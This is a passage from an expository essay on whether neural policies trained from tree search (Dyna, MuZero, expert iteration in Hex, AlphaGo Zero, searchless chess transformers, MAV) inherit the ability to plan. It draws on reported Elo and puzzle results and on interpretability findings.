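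With an accurate model and enough computation time, a tree search will find the best move, whereas making an amortised network larger only brings it closer to the best possible fit to its training data, including any mistakes in the data.

The distinction is useful but easy to overinterpret. Its supporters suggest that a network with a fixed number of layers and no recurrence is badly suited to direct optimization. Critics reply that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs, and that such networks can compute a very wide range of functions. A language model also takes its own earlier output as input, which gives it a loop that a single pass through the network lacks. A network trained to imitate people who plan might do best by planning, although heuristics might be enough.

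"Amortised" is a good description of how a policy was trained, but not necessarily of what it computes when it acts. A policy trained to map situations to solutions may still work out each solution at decision time, because that may be the best way to find it.

### The case for inheritance

The simplest argument that a policy inherits planning is that it may make the same choices as a planner in every state that matters. If nobody can tell them apart by their behavior, it seems pedantic to say that only one of them plans.

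The policy's history also explains why it works. In the two-corridor task, the table agent goes left because a model predicted a reward of 10 in room A and the agent stored the result. It is also true that the agent goes left because its entry for left is 9, but that explanation is less informative because it makes the fit between the agent's numbers and the building look like a coincidence.

Sutton described Dyna as *compiling* planning into reactions, a misleading comparison that makes it sound natural for the policy to inherit planning. A compiled sorting program is the same program in a faster form, so it can still sort any list. Filling in a value table is more like running the sorting program once and saving the sorted list, which is correct and quick to read but can't be used to sort other lists.

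### Three test cases

Suppose researchers run MuZero in every state of a small game, record its choices in a table and then discard MuZero. The table inherits all of the planner's conclusions for that game. If the rewards change, though, the table will keep giving the old choices, while a planner with a corrected model would recompute them.

A defender of inheritance could add an entry for every combination of state and rewards, and the larger table would pass this test too. But it would fail when a wall moved, and after each such change the researchers would have to run the planner again to fill in new entries. "Every state that matters" therefore means every state that somebody thought of in advance, and handling the others still requires the planner.

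Suppose one network learned by imitating a tree search, another learned by model-free trial and error, and by coincidence they ended up with exactly the same weights. Like the two identical value tables, they will always act alike. But if what counts as planning depends partly on how a network learned, one of them may be planning while the other is not.

Some properties depend on a thing's origin. A perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because of where it came from. People have legal reasons to care about a banknote's origin, but they usually ask whether an agent plans because they want to know what it will do when circumstances change. The agent's weights, inputs and memory determine that.

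The same case also suggests that a policy can learn to plan even if no planner was used in its training. If the network that imitated a search has learned to search internally, so has its twin, which was trained without one. The recurrent Sokoban network is a real model-free agent that seems to have learned a simple kind of planning.

Suppose a third corridor that was not in training appears, with a reward of 12 at the end. The simulating agent, once its model includes the corridor, values it at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8 and takes it. The table agent has no entry for it. A neural network would produce an answer, but its quality would depend on how the network generalises.

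If a network keeps choosing well in situations unlike those in its training data, it has probably learned more than a set of conclusions, but it may have learned a good general heuristic rather than a search. Failure in such situations doesn't rule out search either, because planners that rely on learned components, such as MuZero, can also fail there.

### What networks keep from the searches they copy

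Chess and Go have too many positions to store in a table, so a network that learns from a planner in those games has to generalise. Researchers can measure how much of the planner's strength the network keeps when it plays without the planner.

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, did this with Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. In their method, *expert iteration*, a network learns to imitate a tree search and then guides the next round of searches, which produces better moves to imitate. *Policy Gradient Search* (2019) explains that the method needs both because a search finds strong moves only for the position it starts from, and the network can generalise to other positions.

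The first network learned to copy a tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move. After training on about 400,000 of the search's moves, the network won 87 of 162 games against it, so the two were about equally strong. The search was fairly easy to match because it evaluated positions by playing them out at random. When the network guided the search, it won 97% of games against the original search. Later networks comfortably beat earlier versions of the search.

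The Hex study also compared two training targets. One network learned only which move the search chose, and the other learned what share of its visits the search gave to each move. Both mispredicted the search's choice about 47% of the time, but the second network was 50 Elo points stronger, probably because its mistakes came where the choice mattered less. A policy can therefore keep much of a planner's strength while often disagreeing with its choices.

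The gap was far larger in Go. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero on 29 million games against itself, with the network learning to match the results of its own searches. The full program, searching for five seconds per move, had a rating of 5,185, while the network alone had 3,055. A 200-point lead corresponds to winning about 75% of games, so with a gap of 2,130 points the network would almost never win.

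Still, the network had inherited a great deal. Its rating was close to that of the first AlphaGo (3,144), which had used search to beat the European champion.

### Chess without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested the limits of this approach in chess. They took 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess engine at the time, estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion estimates, each of which took Stockfish up to 50 milliseconds. A transformer with 270 million parameters learned to predict them. To play, it estimates the chance of winning after each legal move and picks the move with the highest chance.

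The chess program reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Memorizing positions can't explain this, since only 1.33% of the starting positions in its test puzzles had appeared in training.

| Player | Tree search during play | Tournament Elo | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer trained on Stockfish's estimates | No | 2,299 | 95.4% |
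| Stockfish 16, as used for training | Yes | 2,711 | 99.8% |
| AlphaZero, policy network | No | 1,777 | 56.1% |
| AlphaZero, value network | No | 1,992 | 82.0% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,470 | 95.6% |
| Leela, policy network | No | 2,292 | 88.6% |
| Leela, value network | No | 2,418 | 95.9% |
| Leela, 400 simulations | Yes | 2,858 | 99.6% |

The transformer almost matched AlphaZero with search on puzzles, but it was about 400 Elo points weaker than its teacher, Stockfish. With that gap, it should score about 9% against Stockfish. The programs differ in their training and in how much of the game's history they receive, so comparing a network with and without search is more reliable than comparing different programs. AlphaZero and Leela each gained more than 400 points from search.

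The transformer also sometimes failed to win positions in which it was far ahead. Stockfish reports a forced checkmate as a number of moves, but Ruoss and colleagues converted all of these reports to a 100% chance of winning, so the network couldn't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five. It sometimes switched between ways of winning without completing any of them, which could lead to a draw.

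To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the top five moves when all of them seemed more than 99% certain to win, so the "searchless" player did use some search. The problem also shows how a network can inherit a conclusion without the plan behind it. Stockfish had found a sequence of moves that forced mate, but the network learned only that the position was won.

Another version of the network learned the values of positions instead of moves. It chose a move by evaluating the position each legal move would lead to, which is one-step decision-time planning with the rules of chess as the model. It solved 77.5% of puzzles, while a network of the same size that learned the values of moves solved 83.3%. Most of the difference seems to come from the move-value network having far more training data.

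In simulated control, the network that imitates TD-MPC2's planner matched the planner in some collections of tasks but not in others.

### Training on the steps of a search

A network can also learn from the steps of a search, not just its results. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues tried this in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (2024, revised 2025), using a transformer that reads and writes board games as text. Their base model, MAV, has 2.7 billion parameters and can write out the board after a move, list the legal moves and estimate the value of each.

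MAV is a good world model of chess. It wrote the board after a move correctly in essentially all the ordinary puzzle positions tested, and in 99.6% of randomly generated positions that would never occur in a real game. Its rating was about 2,923 when it played directly from its estimates. When a separate program ran a tree search and used MAV to predict the result of every move, the rating rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations per move and 3,209 with 2,000. These ratings are approximate because the searching versions are too slow for the fast games on which the scale is based.

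So a player that picks moves straight from the network's estimates and a player that plans can use the same weights. They differ in whether they use the network to predict what would happen next.

Schultz and colleagues then trained a version of MAV to run the search itself. They wrote out search trees as text and used them for 40% of the examples in a further round of training. Each search example gives the number of moves to consider and how far to look ahead. It then lists the best moves in the current position, the boards they lead to, and the best replies and their values, followed by the move chosen on that basis.

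In the two-corridor task, ordinary distillation would train a network to output "left" in the start room. Training on the search would instead teach it to output something like "left leads to corridor L, then room A, worth 9; right leads to corridor R, then room B, worth 3.6; choose left". If it learned to do this correctly for many buildings, it could also plan in a new one.

The chess model produced a tree of the right shape for 99.6% of 5,980 positions, and it played better when asked for larger trees. In one position, it first rated a move to d6 highest. After writing out the likely replies to its top three moves, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

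This is strong evidence that the model acquired a procedure. To confirm that the model uses the comparison, researchers could edit a value in the tree before it chooses, as with other written reasoning.

### Why strong play leaves internal search open

Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a transformer can learn an approximation of Stockfish's search-based algorithm. The network approximates the function that Stockfish computes, since it gives positions values similar to Stockfish's, but their experiments don't show whether it also approximates the steps Stockfish takes to compute those values.

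Their network has no tree search around it, and nobody built one into it. But to predict the result of a search, a network may have to work out some of what the search would find. If so, Hubinger and colleagues were right that strong chess requires something like internal search. A large enough set of heuristics may also be sufficient, in which case they were wrong. A rating can't distinguish these possibilities, because it measures how good the moves are, not how the network found them.

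The number of layers gives a small clue. Ruoss and colleagues tested smaller networks with the same number of parameters but different depths.

| Layers | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| 2 | 54.7% |
| 4 | 40.5% |
| 8 | 79.5% |
| 16 | 81.3% |
| 32 | 79.5% |

Looking ahead one move at a time would take a network several layers, so we would expect shallow networks to do badly. But recognising a complicated pattern can take several layers too. It is also hard to explain why four layers did worse than two.

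The gains from adding search also don't establish whether a network plans internally. A network that looked three moves ahead internally could still benefit from an outside search that looked further, while one with no internal search might gain very little if its value estimates were poor, because the outside search would rely on them.

Researchers therefore have to look inside the network, as they have done with Leela. Its look-ahead sometimes finds the right move, but later layers replace it with another. In those cases, the network has learned part of a planning procedure but still doesn't output the move its training was meant to teach.

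### What training history can tell us

Training history is evidence about how a policy works, and its strength depends on what the training required. It is strongest when the training targets include the steps of a search, as in Schultz and colleagues' final model. It is weaker when the targets contain only the results of searches, even in a game with too many positions to memorise. Training history alone is weak evidence about how Dreamer's actor works, because the actor only has to produce good actions and many control tasks may not require it to look ahead. Training history adds nothing for a small table because we can see the whole mechanism.

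Training history can count as part of planning only if we are describing the larger system that did the training. It is reasonable to say that MuZero planned during training and that its policy network is a product of that planning, but it doesn't follow that the network plans when it runs alone.

A policy's training history can reveal mistakes the policy is likely to have inherited, even if that history doesn't make it a planner. A policy trained in a model may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and one that copied a short search may miss whatever lay beyond the search's horizon. For example, the chess transformer's trouble finishing games is easy to predict from how Ruoss and colleagues labelled forced mates.
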